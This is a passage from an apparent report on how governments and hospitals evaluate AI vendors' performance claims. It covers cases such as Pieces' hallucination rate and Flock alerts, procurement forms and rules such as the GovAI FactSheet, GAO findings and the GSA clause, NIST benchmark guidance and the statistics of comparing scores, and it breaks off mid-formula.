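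Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that summarizes patients' conditions, and at least four large Texas hospitals used it. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with the company. He alleged, without offering a competing measurement, that this and similar figures were likely inaccurate and might have misled hospitals about the product's safety.

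By the rule for clean records given earlier, a company would have to check about 300,000 independent summaries and find no severe hallucinations to support a rate that low at the usual 95% level. If its checks caught only half of the errors, it would need about 600,000. The rate also depends on what counts as "severe", so a hospital that saw only the rate could not tell which mistakes the company had excluded.

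Pieces denied any wrongdoing, said it had represented its hallucination rate accurately, and complained that the Texas attorney general's announcement misrepresented the agreement. The settlement imposed no fine, but if Pieces advertises such a metric, it must explain what the metric means and how it was calculated, or have an independent auditor substantiate the claim. The problem Texas identified was therefore missing evidence for a poorly defined metric. The state did not publish its own error rate, so the case is not evidence that the summaries were unsafe.

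### Why most published cases are failures

Roseville's 71% comes from just one of about 6,000 communities that use Flock, and it was not selected at random. A town whose cameras work well has little reason to count its alerts, and journalists tend to request records where somebody has complained. Roseville's rate may be close to the worst in the country or fairly ordinary.

The Institute for Justice searched news reports and court records and found at least 27 cases since 2018 in which innocent drivers suffered because of errors involving fixed plate readers. About one third were machine errors, and the rest involved people who entered wrong information or misread the system's output. The institute thinks 27 is probably an undercount, because no comprehensive record exists. Calculating a rate would also require the number of stops that the cameras prompted. The institute knows of only one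 place that regularly published such figures, Oak Park in Illinois, where typically a third or more of the stops that followed a Flock alert ended with police releasing the driver because of data problems. Oak Park ended its contract in August 2025.

Vendors, by contrast, select success stories. Flock's chief executive has claimed that its technology "solved" a million crimes in a year, but CBS News' *Flock's CEO claims its tech "solved" 1 million crimes last year* (2026) reports that the company's own methodology undercuts that figure. Averaging the success stories with the failures would not correct for either kind of selection.

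Studies that cover every site in a network avoid much of this problem. Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023) tested Epic's sepsis model at nine hospitals in one group in Missouri and Illinois. The AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.73, so Michigan's 0.63 was not unusual. The model tended to do worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and patients had more coexisting illnesses. A hospital in the group could not safely have relied on another member's validation.

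## How public buyers choose, and what they are told

Police in Roseville could count false alerts only because the cameras were already running. A city that is still choosing a system depends mostly on what vendors tell it, and vendors sometimes disclose little on the forms they complete for American cities.

### The GovAI FactSheet

American state and local governments formed the GovAI Coalition in 2023 to share practical tools for managing AI, and more than 600 public bodies now belong to it. Its AI FactSheet is a form with 23 open-ended questions for vendors about matters such as a system's purpose, training data and measured performance. In practice, vendors have to complete one before they join the coalition or sell to its members. The coalition keeps a public register of the forms, but it mainly reviews them for completeness rather than accuracy.

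*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 forms that vendors had submitted by October 2025. Two researchers independently scored each form, using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit, and then settled their disagreements. A score of 1 meant little or no relevant information, 2 partial information and 3 substantive information. The scores measure how much information a vendor disclosed, not whether the information was true.

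Vendors did best at explaining what their systems were for, such as processing building permits or spotting urban blight, but only 16 of the 39 forms earned the top score for this. On training data, 7 forms got the top score, 10 the middle one and 22 the lowest. One vendor said only that it had used "tens of thousands of images".

The form also asks which metrics the vendor uses and how well the system currently performs on them. In 21 of the 39 forms, the vendor reported no performance results, though 18 of those 21 mentioned a metric, such as accuracy. No answer to this question earned the top score. None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset, so an official could not use two completed forms to compare the products.

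The numbers that vendors did give were hard to interpret. One reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". Chance alone would give that figure a 95% range of about 82% to 98% if the test had 50 questions, or 88% to 92% if it had 1,000. The vendor of an office chatbot gave a better answer, explaining that it counted responses that were correct and addressed the question, and reporting 79.5% against a target of 90%. It scored 2 because it described no method, but by reporting that it had missed its target, it at least showed that it was not choosing only flattering figures. A third vendor, asked about performance, reported that its system cut the time staff spent writing reports by 70% to 90%. A manager would want to know that, but a system that saves time can still make serious mistakes.

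### Why vendors disclose little

Kuehnert and colleagues also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies. Eight of the nine vendor representatives worked for organisations with 50 people or fewer.

Vendors gave several reasons for their thin answers. Because the register is public and searchable, many treat the form as an advertisement, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. They also expect public records laws to make anything they tell a government available to the public, including their competitors. One vendor called its methods "our edge" and would not put them on the form. Many vendors also build their products on another company's language model, so they do not know what data went into it.

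These reasons explain the gaps on training data much better than the gaps on performance. A vendor can test its chatbot on 500 questions and report how many it answered correctly without revealing how the chatbot works or knowing how OpenAI or Google trained the underlying model. A vendor that reports no results more likely never ran a proper test or did not like the result. But because more than half of the vendors gave no results, a blank answer is only weak evidence of a poor product.

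Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the FactSheet works better as the start of a conversation than as an assessment. One vendor wrote that poor results "totally depend on the use case", so the city could describe its own use and ask again. Another said it controlled bias through mandatory human review, and the city could ask who the reviewers are and what they check. One official recalled a vendor that answered imperfectly but openly because it trusted the city not to use the answers against it. The researchers advise the coalition not to certify products on the form alone, and advise cities to add independent audits, pilots or their own tests.

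A conversation helps only if the official knows what to ask. A finance specialist in a small city told the researchers that the city wanted to know only how a product solves the problem, not the technical detail. That is a reasonable question, but a vendor can answer it with a sales pitch unless the buyer asks for a measured result.

The findings probably do not represent all public-sector vendors. Everyone interviewed was involved with the coalition or with evaluating AI for government, and the researchers volunteered with the coalition. Vendors that avoid voluntary disclosure may reveal even less. But vendors could tell buyers considerably more in confidence later in a purchase, and the forms would not show it.

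### What federal agencies told Congress's auditor

Federal agencies have far larger budgets than most cities, but they report similar problems. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed purchases at the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examines 13 purchases at four of these agencies in depth, based on 44 contracts and agreements and interviews with the officials responsible. GAO chose the 13 for variety, so they cannot show how common a problem is across the government.

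Officials at all five agencies described difficulties in six areas:

- finding technical experts
- protecting government data and securing rights to intellectual property
- buying quickly enough to keep up with AI
- defining requirements and contract terms
- testing before purchase and evaluating continuously afterwards
- understanding prices and total costs.

The shortage of experts directly affects the choice of vendor. Veterans Affairs officials buying software to help assess benefit claims said they struggled to set criteria for comparing bids because they lacked technical expertise. Better published scores would not have solved this, since someone would still have had to decide which scores matter for benefit claims.

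Officials at NIST said that no well-defined universal tests exist for AI services because the services vary so much. A contract can also limit the testing a buyer can require. One team at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted generative AI to help communities plan for disasters, and used an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long. Its terms did not let the team require the vendor to test the system after the award.

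Sometimes an agency has no requirement to test an AI system against. GSA bought maintenance-tracking software, and the vendor added a chatbot that GSA had not asked for. GAO accepts that agencies can get new capabilities faster this way, but warns that without contract terms for AI, they risk unexpected costs and a system that becomes less reliable over time.

Agencies also fail to record what they learn. Veterans Affairs retired a system for finding signs of suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey answers before it entered production, because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify its cost. Officials recorded no lessons, although the department had several other AI purchases for suicide prevention. At FEMA, officials found that a model for assessing damage from aerial images was poor at distinguishing types of dwelling. They expected more errors in regions unlike those in its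 training images, but did not document what they had told the vendor. FEMA then kept the vendor for another twelve months and had retired the system by February 2026.

Two programmes came closer to testing products before committing to them. Officials on Maven, a military system that looks for potential targets in images, gave small contracts to several vendors and tried their products before making larger purchases. GSA runs a set of tests on the models in USAi, its chatbot service for federal staff, partly to find out whether new versions are worth their often much higher prices.

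GAO recommended that Defense, Homeland Security, GSA and Veterans Affairs each require their officials to collect lessons from AI purchases and submit them to a shared repository. All four agreed. If the records include measured error rates, other agencies will have evidence that does not come from the vendor. But an agency that never tested its system will have only impressions to share, and GAO did not recommend that any agency test more.

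### Chile's sandbox and Australia's model clauses

The same lack of expertise appears in other countries. The Open Contracting Partnership, a non-profit that works on public purchasing, drew on interviews and workshops with more than 50 practitioners and experts for its guide *Buying AI*. Its announcement of the guide, *Governments risk “expensive failures” without smarter AI procurement, new report warns*, reports that many agencies buy ready-made AI tools without the expertise to check vendors' claims or prices. It also criticises cautious approval processes that delay even low-risk projects.

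Chile's national digital agency built an internal "sandbox", a controlled environment where it tests vendors' claims before full deployment. This lets officials measure a product's performance themselves while they can still reject it. The sandbox is a promising model, but the announcement includes no results, such as how many products fell short of their vendors' claims, so it is not yet evidence that the sandbox helped buyers choose better.

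Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has written policies, technical standards and model contract clauses for AI, which it updates regularly. It built them into the online marketplace where agencies look for technology, so officials see them while they are choosing. According to the Open Contracting Partnership, agencies still tend to involve their procurement and technical staff too late. If technical staff first see a product after the contract is signed, a model clause on testing does little to help the agency.

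### The American federal rules

The main federal guidance on buying AI is Memorandum M-25-22, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. According to GAO, it says that agencies evaluating a system independently should use data that the vendor cannot access and that closely resembles what the system will handle in use. This would give agencies very good evidence, because the vendor cannot prepare its product for questions it has not seen and the results show how the system performs on the agency's own work. However, OMB only encourages agencies to test before awarding a contract, whereas it expects them to include contract terms on data, intellectual property and avoiding dependence on one vendor.

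OMB's later memorandum on language models, M-26-04 of December 2025, has weaker evidence requirements. It implements an executive order requiring agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles". At a minimum, agencies must obtain the vendor's acceptable-use policy, guidance for users, a way for users to give feedback, and model, system or data cards. Developers write those cards, so an agency that obtains only the minimum relies on developer-reported results.

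GSA has gone further with a contract clause for language models. It published a draft in June 2026 and the final version in late September, and the clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. GSA adopted it as a "class deviation", a policy that applies before formal rulemaking, which is still to come (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

Under the final clause, the government may run automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness and safety, and may suspend its use at any time. The contractor must report within seven days any material change that degrades performance or weakens safeguards. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, notes that GSA also pairs notice of model changes with access to the successor model, so that the buyer can test it. The June draft required contractors to give 30 days' notice before replacing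 a model, according to Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*.

The provisions differ greatly in how much they tell a buyer.

| Provision | What it gives the buyer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The government may assess the model itself | Evidence from its own tests | The agency needs test material and staff |
| Access to a successor model | Evidence before a change takes effect | The agency must have a test ready |
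| Seven-day notice of worse performance | Disclosure that helps with monitoring | The contractor has to notice the change and judge it material |
| Documents and testing methods on request | Disclosure | The request must relate to "unbiased AI principles" |
| "Reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy | Assurance | The contract sets no error rate to check |
| Subcontractors' attestations | Assurance | The signatories vouch for themselves |
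| Suspension at any time | A way out | The agency still needs evidence to know when to use it |

The right to test is the most valuable of these because it does not depend on the contractor's candour. The law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) adds that the clause overrides a contractor's conflicting terms of service, so those terms should not prevent testing. But agencies must use the right to get any evidence from it, and those in GAO's review were short of people who could do the testing.

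The clause also covers only products in which a language model is a material feature, so it would not help a buyer of ordinary licence plate readers or of a sepsis model like Epic's. Private companies can borrow its terms, and Zava recommends that they do so when they renew contracts, but few have GSA's bargaining power.

### Contractors' objections

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that Palantir, a data-analysis company, asked GSA to withdraw the draft. Palantir sells a platform that runs other companies' models, and called it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for models it does not control. Nvidia argued that the rule would exclude open models, because their publishers may never see government data or have any relationship with the government, and so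 could not meet the obligations.

Both companies had a commercial interest in lighter rules, but they were right that a contractor cannot honestly guarantee how another company trained a model. GSA partly accepted the argument. The final clause passes obligations down only to subcontractors that handle government data, and it exempts fully open models from the requirements on foreign control. Most open-weight models don't qualify for this exemption, because the developer must also publish the training data and code.

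Few of the objections reported in Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026) were aimed at the government's right to run tests. One exception came from Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. She supports testing models for bias but objects that the final clause also allows tests for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase open to very different readings. A contractor cannot prepare for a test that vague, and an official could use it to reject a vendor for political reasons.

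The June draft also let the government keep its benchmarks, test data and methods secret. Secrecy protects the test, but it makes mistakes in the government's set-up hard for the vendor to find, and outside set-ups for OpenAI's gpt-oss models were sometimes faulty. The draft gave vendors some protection by requiring the government to explain why it terminated a contract.

### Small vendors and slow purchases

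Some contractors argue that heavier demands will drive out small vendors and delay useful purchases. The Professional Services Council, an association of government contractors, called the draft's obligations for developers of open-weight models unworkable and asked for a phased introduction and lighter compliance burdens (PSC (2026)). After GSA issued the final clause, the Alliance for Digital Innovation, another industry group, welcomed many of the changes but told Will that parts of the clause could still make it harder for technology companies to sell to the government.

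The concern about small firms is plausible, because a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and compliance staff over many contracts and a firm of ten people cannot. In Kuehnert and colleagues' interviews, small firms without such staff were the most afraid of exposing trade secrets.

Nobody has yet measured the clause's effect on who sells to the government. Konkel (2026), in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*, reported a deal with a small Maryland software firm four days after the clause became mandatory. It was the first direct contract with a small business under OneGov, GSA's programme for negotiating technology purchases for the whole government, which had been running for about 18 months by then. The deal shows that a small firm can still win such a contract, but the long wait for the first one shows that small firms had trouble before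 the clause existed.

The evidence on delay is stronger. Senior Veterans Affairs officials told GAO that awarding a contract under the ordinary federal rules can take two years, and that by then the product is no longer innovative. A model tested at the start may no longer be for sale by the end. But the FEMA team that avoided the delay also gave up the right to require testing, so buying faster can leave an agency with less evidence about what it bought.

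Attestations and records of due diligence cost a small firm nearly as much as a large one, and the buyer learns little from them about how often the product fails. Testing by the buyer takes up the agency's time but requires little from the vendor beyond access. It can also help an unknown firm with a good product. Most of the vendors Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed supported more rigorous evaluation, often because it would set their products apart. An agency worried about the burden on small vendors should therefore reduce paperwork before testing.

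Agencies can limit delays by matching their demands to the risk. OMB separates "high-impact" uses, in which an AI system's output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, from other uses. It wants agencies to identify high-impact uses early and tell vendors what documentation they will need. An agency can reasonably buy a tool that drafts internal memos after a short trial, but a system that helps decide veterans' benefits needs much more testing, even if the purchase takes longer.

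## Common standards and tests that developers cannot see

No universal tests exist for AI services, so buyers have to compare scores from different tests. Governments are trying two remedies. One is to agree on how everyone should run and report a test. The other is to have a single body run the test, using questions that no developer has seen. Shared rules are cheaper and can cover more systems, while a central test produces evidence that does not depend on the developer.

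### NIST's draft rules for benchmarks

In January 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models, published NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks of language models and agents. The draft is mainly for technical staff, but CAISI also asked procurement specialists to comment by 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST's list of the centre's publications in early December included no final version.

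The draft follows the order in which an evaluator works.

| Stage | What an evaluator should do | What a buyer can look for |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | State what the test is for, then choose benchmarks that fit | A purpose close to the buyer's own |
| Protocol | Design the test, record its settings, track results and look for bugs | The harness, the settings and the number of trials per question |
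| Analysis and reporting | Calculate the uncertainty, share details and make only qualified claims | Claims no wider than the test behind them |

A qualified claim includes the test conditions. "GPT-6 Astra scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3" becomes "Astra scored 99.9% with its developer's memory features, at the best of six effort levels, and 63% in the standard harness". The claim should also cover only what the benchmark measured. NIST notes in a list of open questions about measurement that developers often claim a skill such as mathematical reasoning when the benchmark measured only the accuracy of answers to mathematics problems.

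Researchers at Princeton University praised this structure but objected that the draft concentrates on accuracy and neglects reliability. Their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds 70% of the time. If it always fails the same 30% of tasks, a company can give those tasks to people. If it has a 30% chance of failing any task, the company can't tell which ones to check. Both agents get the same score on a single run, but over five runs the first completes 70% of tasks every time, while the second completes only 17% (0.7^5) every time.

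The Princeton researchers therefore want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, whereas the draft treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 while reliability barely improved. They call these findings preliminary, and the framework they recommend is their own. Five runs also cost five times as much as one, which is easier to justify for an agent that will act alone than for a drafting tool whose output a person reads.

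### What to hold constant

In its draft, NIST tells evaluators to make tests comparable and to get good performance from each model, but these aims can conflict. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science offers one way to reconcile them in *Best Practice*, its July 2026 guidance for third-party evaluators. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya.

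The network separates scoring an answer from producing it. Evaluators should always score every model's answers with the same criteria and graders. How far they standardise the prompts and settings depends on what they want to know:

- To learn the most a model can do, they should find prompts that suit that model.
- To learn how it will do in a customer service product, they should imitate the prompts and conversations that customers will produce.
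- To learn which model would work best in existing software without changes, they should use that software's prompts for all the candidates.

Many buyers face the last case, which applies the network's principle but is not the network's own example. By the same principle, evaluators can reasonably publish both a common-harness score and a best-case score.

Tuning prompts gives an evaluator many chances to pick a lucky result, so the network wants a record of every change, the reason for it and its effect on the score. It also wants evaluators to compare an automatic grader's marks with human judgements on a representative sample. Using the same grader for every model is not enough, because a language model that favours answers in its own style will still give an advantage to models that write that way.

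The guidance does not cover tests of agents, tests of safeguards, or how to interpret results. Agent tests produced some of the largest gaps between harnesses, but for guidance on those tests the network refers readers back to NIST's unfinished draft and to several academic papers.

### Accuracy on the questions and beyond them

Two evaluators who follow the same protocol can report different uncertainties for the same score. NIST's *New Report* (February 2026), which introduces NIST AI 800-3, a publication on benchmark statistics, explains that they may be estimating different kinds of accuracy. *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's performance on the questions in the benchmark, while *generalized accuracy* is its performance on the wider population of similar questions, from which the benchmark is treated as a sample.

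Suppose that a benchmark has *n* questions and the evaluator puts each one to the model *K* times. Let *pᵢ* be the model's probability of answering question *i* correctly. Let *W* be the average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*), which is high when the model is erratic on individual questions, and let *B* be the variance of *pᵢ* from question to question. The standard errors are

benchmark accuracy: √( *W* / (*nK*) )

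generalized accuracy: √( *B* / *n* + *W* / (*nK*) ).

More runs reduce only the part that contains *W*, so reducing the other part takes more questions. With a single run, the second formula equals the usual √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ), because *B* and *W* add up to *p*(1 − *p*).

A hypothetical model answers 75% of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond correctly every time, gets 5% wrong every time, and is right half the time on the other 20%. Its accuracy is 85%, *W* is 0.05, and *B* is 0.0775.

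| Runs per question | Standard error, benchmark accuracy | Standard error, generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 points | 2.5 points |
| 5 | 0.7 points | 2.1 points |
| 20 | 0.4 points | 2.0 points |

Suppose a rival always answers 72% of the questions correctly, always gets 8% wrong, and is also right half the time on the remaining 20%. It scores 82%. After five runs, the standard error of the difference in benchmark accuracy is 1.0 point, so the 3-point lead is clearly real on these questions. For generalized accuracy, some of the error cancels because both models answered the same questions. But even if the two models' chances of success on each question have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is about 2.3 points, and the lead could easily be due to chance.

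Both conclusions can be true because a 3-point difference on a 198-question test is only about six questions. The first model may reliably get six facts right that the rival gets wrong, and a different set of 198 questions might not cover those facts.

Benchmark accuracy is the right measure for checking whether a developer's published score can be reproduced, because both sides used the same questions. A buyer choosing a model usually needs generalized accuracy, because its staff will not be asking the questions in GPQA Diamond. But generalized accuracy extends the result only to similar science questions, so it gives no assurance about how the model will handle insurance claims or building permits.

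NIST also recommends a method that is common in other fields, the generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, it treats the chance of a correct answer as depending on the model's ability and the question's difficulty:

log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = ability − difficulty.

Using data on 22 language models and three benchmarks, NIST found that this method often gave narrower ranges for generalized accuracy than simple averaging, although it requires more assumptions. It can also identify unusual questions. On GPQA Diamond, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to the questions' difficulty for the models.

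The method can show the difference in reliability that the Princeton researchers described. A set of models averaged about 83% on two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. Their results on each question were more consistent for reading tables than for judging logical arguments, so a company could more easily learn which tables to avoid than which arguments a model would misjudge on a given day.

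### Tests that match the use

European policy also asks whether a result holds outside the test. According to the international network, the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate three things:

- **internal validity**, meaning that the result reflects the property being tested and not a fault in the set-up
- **external validity**, meaning that results from the test carry over to real conditions
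- **reproducibility**, meaning that someone who repeats the test gets a consistent result.

These requirements are sensible, and many of the scores in launch announcements would probably not meet them. However, signing the code is voluntary, and the chapter covers the most advanced models and their large-scale risks, so a buyer cannot assume that a signatory's coding or customer service scores met the same requirements.

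NIST offers a more direct tool for organisations whose needs no public benchmark covers. In August 2026 it published a draft of NIST AI 200-2, described in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The framework is a four-stage method in which an organisation starts from its own objectives and builds test events that produce data on what it wants to measure. It covers ordinary statistical models as well as language models, so a hospital could use it for a sepsis alarm. However, two hospitals that build different tests cannot use their scores to compare their systems.

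### NIST's sequestered test

A sequestered test, whose questions developers never see, addresses several of these problems. One body chooses the questions, runs every system and scores the results. NIST launched such a programme, the *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, in July 2026.

Organisations can take part in two ways. A data provider contributes an unpublished dataset and a task, and NIST measures leading models on it. A model provider submits a system and learns how it compares with others on the same data. Participation is voluntary. The first three tests ask models to interpret images, as NIST's *AITE Overview* describes:

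| Subject | Trials | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling quantum dots, tiny semiconductor devices | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking variants in human genomes | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public safety events | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

Scores on the two larger tests vary less by chance than scores on most language benchmarks. If a model makes errors in 10% of 10,000 independent trials, the standard error of its error rate is 0.3 percentage points.

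The public safety metric, a detection cost function, is more useful to a buyer than plain accuracy because such functions usually weight missed events and false alarms by how serious each is. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 images show an emergency. System A misses 10 emergencies and raises 198 false alarms, while system B misses 30 and raises 50. System A is better if one missed emergency is worse than about seven false alarms, and system B is better if it is less serious than that. A fire service that would weight the two errors differently from NIST should therefore ask for both error rates and recalculate the ranking.

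NIST says it will post results for all submitted systems and name the organisations that submitted them. This makes it harder for companies to test systems privately and publish only the best result, as they did on Chatbot Arena. A company can still decline to enter, or test its system on similar data before deciding.

The programme is very small so far. According to its road map (NIST, 2026), it launched with results from a single model, listed only as an example, and will accept "a very limited number" of tests and models in the first phase. NIST hopes to include hundreds of datasets and tasks eventually. Its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* warns against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks. The current results are no help to a city buying a chatbot, but a public body with a good private dataset might benefit greatly from contributing it.

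### Face recognition as a precedent

NIST has run a programme of this kind for face recognition since 2000. Vendors submit software, and NIST runs it on photographs the vendors have not seen, such as visa portraits and police mugshots. In 2018 the most accurate algorithm failed to find the right person in about 0.2% of searches, down from about 4% for the best in 2014, but the weakest entrants were far behind.

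In 2019 NIST published tests of 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers, using 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. It measured how often each algorithm wrongly matched photographs of two different people. For many algorithms, this false match rate was 10 to 100 times higher in some demographic groups than in others. Many American algorithms produced more false matches for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, while some algorithms developed in Asia showed no such gap between Asian and white faces. In searches of large databases, some of the most accurate algorithms had no detectable difference in false matches between groups.

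A vendor's average accuracy would have hidden these differences, and a buyer could not have assumed that every product had the same problem. NIST could tell the products apart because it had far more photographs than an ordinary buyer and tested all the software on the same photographs.

The precedent has limits. The software a vendor submits may differ from the version it sells, and a police force that searches with a blurred still from a shop camera will get worse results than NIST gets with a portrait. Face recognition is also unusually well suited to central testing, because whether two photographs show the same person is a matter of fact, while people can disagree about whether a chatbot's answer was helpful.

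### The government's comparison of DeepSeek V4

In April 2026 CAISI also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese language model, against American models on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Developers could not see two of the benchmarks: a private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built.

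NIST concluded that DeepSeek V4 was the most capable Chinese model it had tested and about eight months behind the leading American models. The lag was large in cybersecurity. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 hacking challenges, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 46%, and DeepSeek V4 and the small GPT-5.4 mini each scored 32%. NIST estimated DeepSeek's score from a subset of the challenges, but that is unlikely to explain the 39-point gap between it and GPT-5.5.

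For a buyer, the cost comparison may be more useful than the eight-month figure. CAISI compared the cost of DeepSeek V4 on seven benchmarks with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model. DeepSeek was cheaper on five, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. A company would need to know which of the seven resembled its own work before it could expect a saving.

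Critics accused CAISI of choosing tests that favoured American models. Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) cites an online discussion that called the evaluation "a hit piece" and objected that open-weight developers cannot prepare for held-out tests. That objection is weak because held-out tests are meant to stop anyone from preparing. CAISI replied that it had fixed its set of benchmarks before it saw the results. This rules out dropping tests on which DeepSeek did well, but the initial choice could still have happened to suit American models.

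A stronger criticism is that outsiders cannot check the private tests. If DeepSeek does worse on PortBench than on public benchmarks, it may have tuned its model to the public ones, or CAISI's set-up may have worked badly with the model. Both have happened elsewhere, the first on SWE-bench Verified and the second with gpt-oss-120b. CAISI also belongs to a government that competes with China in AI. Its results would be more credible if a body without that interest could inspect the questions and logs confidentially.

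In June, Hsiao (2026) reported in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on leading models' capabilities. In November, the Associated Press reported that the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, had stopped making its research public (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). But NIST's own list includes an assessment of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August, so the halt may apply mainly to American models. If so, buyers would have official results for only some of the systems on their shortlists.

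### The lawsuit over the White House framework

The administration also has a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. It announced on 3 August 2026 that the framework was final, but Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the administration had not disclosed the document or the testing metrics.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the records on 7 August and sued in early September. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* quotes the group's description of a "secret de facto regulatory regime". The group later narrowed its request to the framework's text, its legal basis, the "trusted partners" named under it, and the terms on which companies join a related clearinghouse. On 30 October the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found,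 60 pages altogether, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One is a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

Some test material has to stay secret, but Protect Democracy did not ask for test questions. NIST's evaluation programme shows that an agency can publish the task, metric and number of trials while protecting the data. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that outsiders also do not know which models the framework covers. Until they know this, a developer's statement that its model passed a government review should not change a buyer's estimate of the model's quality or safety.

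### Uptake and the pace of change

NIST cannot make anyone follow its guidance, and the Evaluation Cards audit found that developers rarely publish even basic settings. A standard can also improve a report without improving the test behind it, and STREAM acknowledges that it has this limit. But a public body buying an AI system can write the three stages of NIST AI 800-2 into its tender and ask every bidder to report results that way, without waiting for the final version.

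Common standards may take a long time to arrive, and a formal international standard takes even longer than NIST's own guidance. In 2025 NIST invited comments on an outline for a "zero draft" on AI testing, an early text meant to fit with the work of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. On 24 November 2026 it opened another consultation, on measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task. This consultation runs until 22 February 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI.

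Models and benchmarks change much faster than standards. In the ten months after NIST published its draft of AI 800-2, OpenAI released both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and withdrew its support from two successive coding benchmarks. A standard that named either benchmark would already be out of date. The draft's advice to state an objective, record the settings and limit the claim doesn't depend on any particular test, so it should last longer.

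Running tests centrally takes more money and staff than writing guidance. The Associated Press reported that the centre had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent director. With those resources, it cannot test every new version of every model.

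## Working out a discount and testing a shortlist

A buyer often has an outsider's score for one product and only the developer's score for another. To compare them, the buyer can discount the developer's score, which means lowering it by the amount such scores are usually too high and treating the result as less certain. The example below uses invented scores and several guesses, so the method matters more than the answer.

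### Scores to set aside

A company wants a model that answers questions about its contracts, and finds five candidates with scores on the same benchmark of about 600 questions. The three highest scores are unusable. System C's 91 comes from an older set of questions. System D's 89 was calculated by treating a question as solved if any of four attempts was right. System E's 88 was achieved by a preview model that its developer never sold. The company could guess a correction for each score, but the ranking would then depend on its guesses.

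Setting a score aside doesn't rule out the system. C may well be the best of the five, and the company can ask C's developer for a score on the current questions or put C straight into a trial.

### The discount

That leaves systems A and B.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A's score, reported by its developer | 84 | Invented |
| B's score, measured by an outsider | 82 | Invented |
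| Test noise for each system (standard deviation) | 1.5 | Assumption, about right for 600 questions |
| Average excess of developers' scores | 1.1 | Assumption that the gap in Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond re-runs applies here |
| Spread of that excess between developers (standard deviation) | 3 | Assumption, to cover A's unknown set-up and selection |

At face value, A leads by 2 points. If the noise in the two scores is independent, the lead has a standard deviation of √(1.5² + 1.5²) = 2.1, and A has an 83% chance of being the better system.

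Subtracting 1.1 lowers A's score to 82.9. Its standard deviation rises to √(3² + 1.5²) = 3.4, while B's stays at 1.5. A now leads by 0.9 points, with a standard deviation of √(3.4² + 1.5²) = 3.7. Assuming a normal distribution, A has about a 60% chance of being more accurate than B on this benchmark in the outsider's set-up, though this may not hold for the company's contracts.

### Shrinkage towards the usual score

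The calculation so far treats every true score as equally plausible before the test, but a buyer usually knows more than that. If most systems of this kind score in the high seventies, a system with a reported 84 is more likely to be an 81 that scored too high than an 87 that scored too low, because more systems have a true score of 81 than of 87.

Shrinkage allows for this by moving each score towards the usual one. Let *m* be the average true score of such systems and *τ* the standard deviation of their true scores, which together make up the prior. Let *x* be the score after any discount and *s* its standard deviation. The best estimate is then

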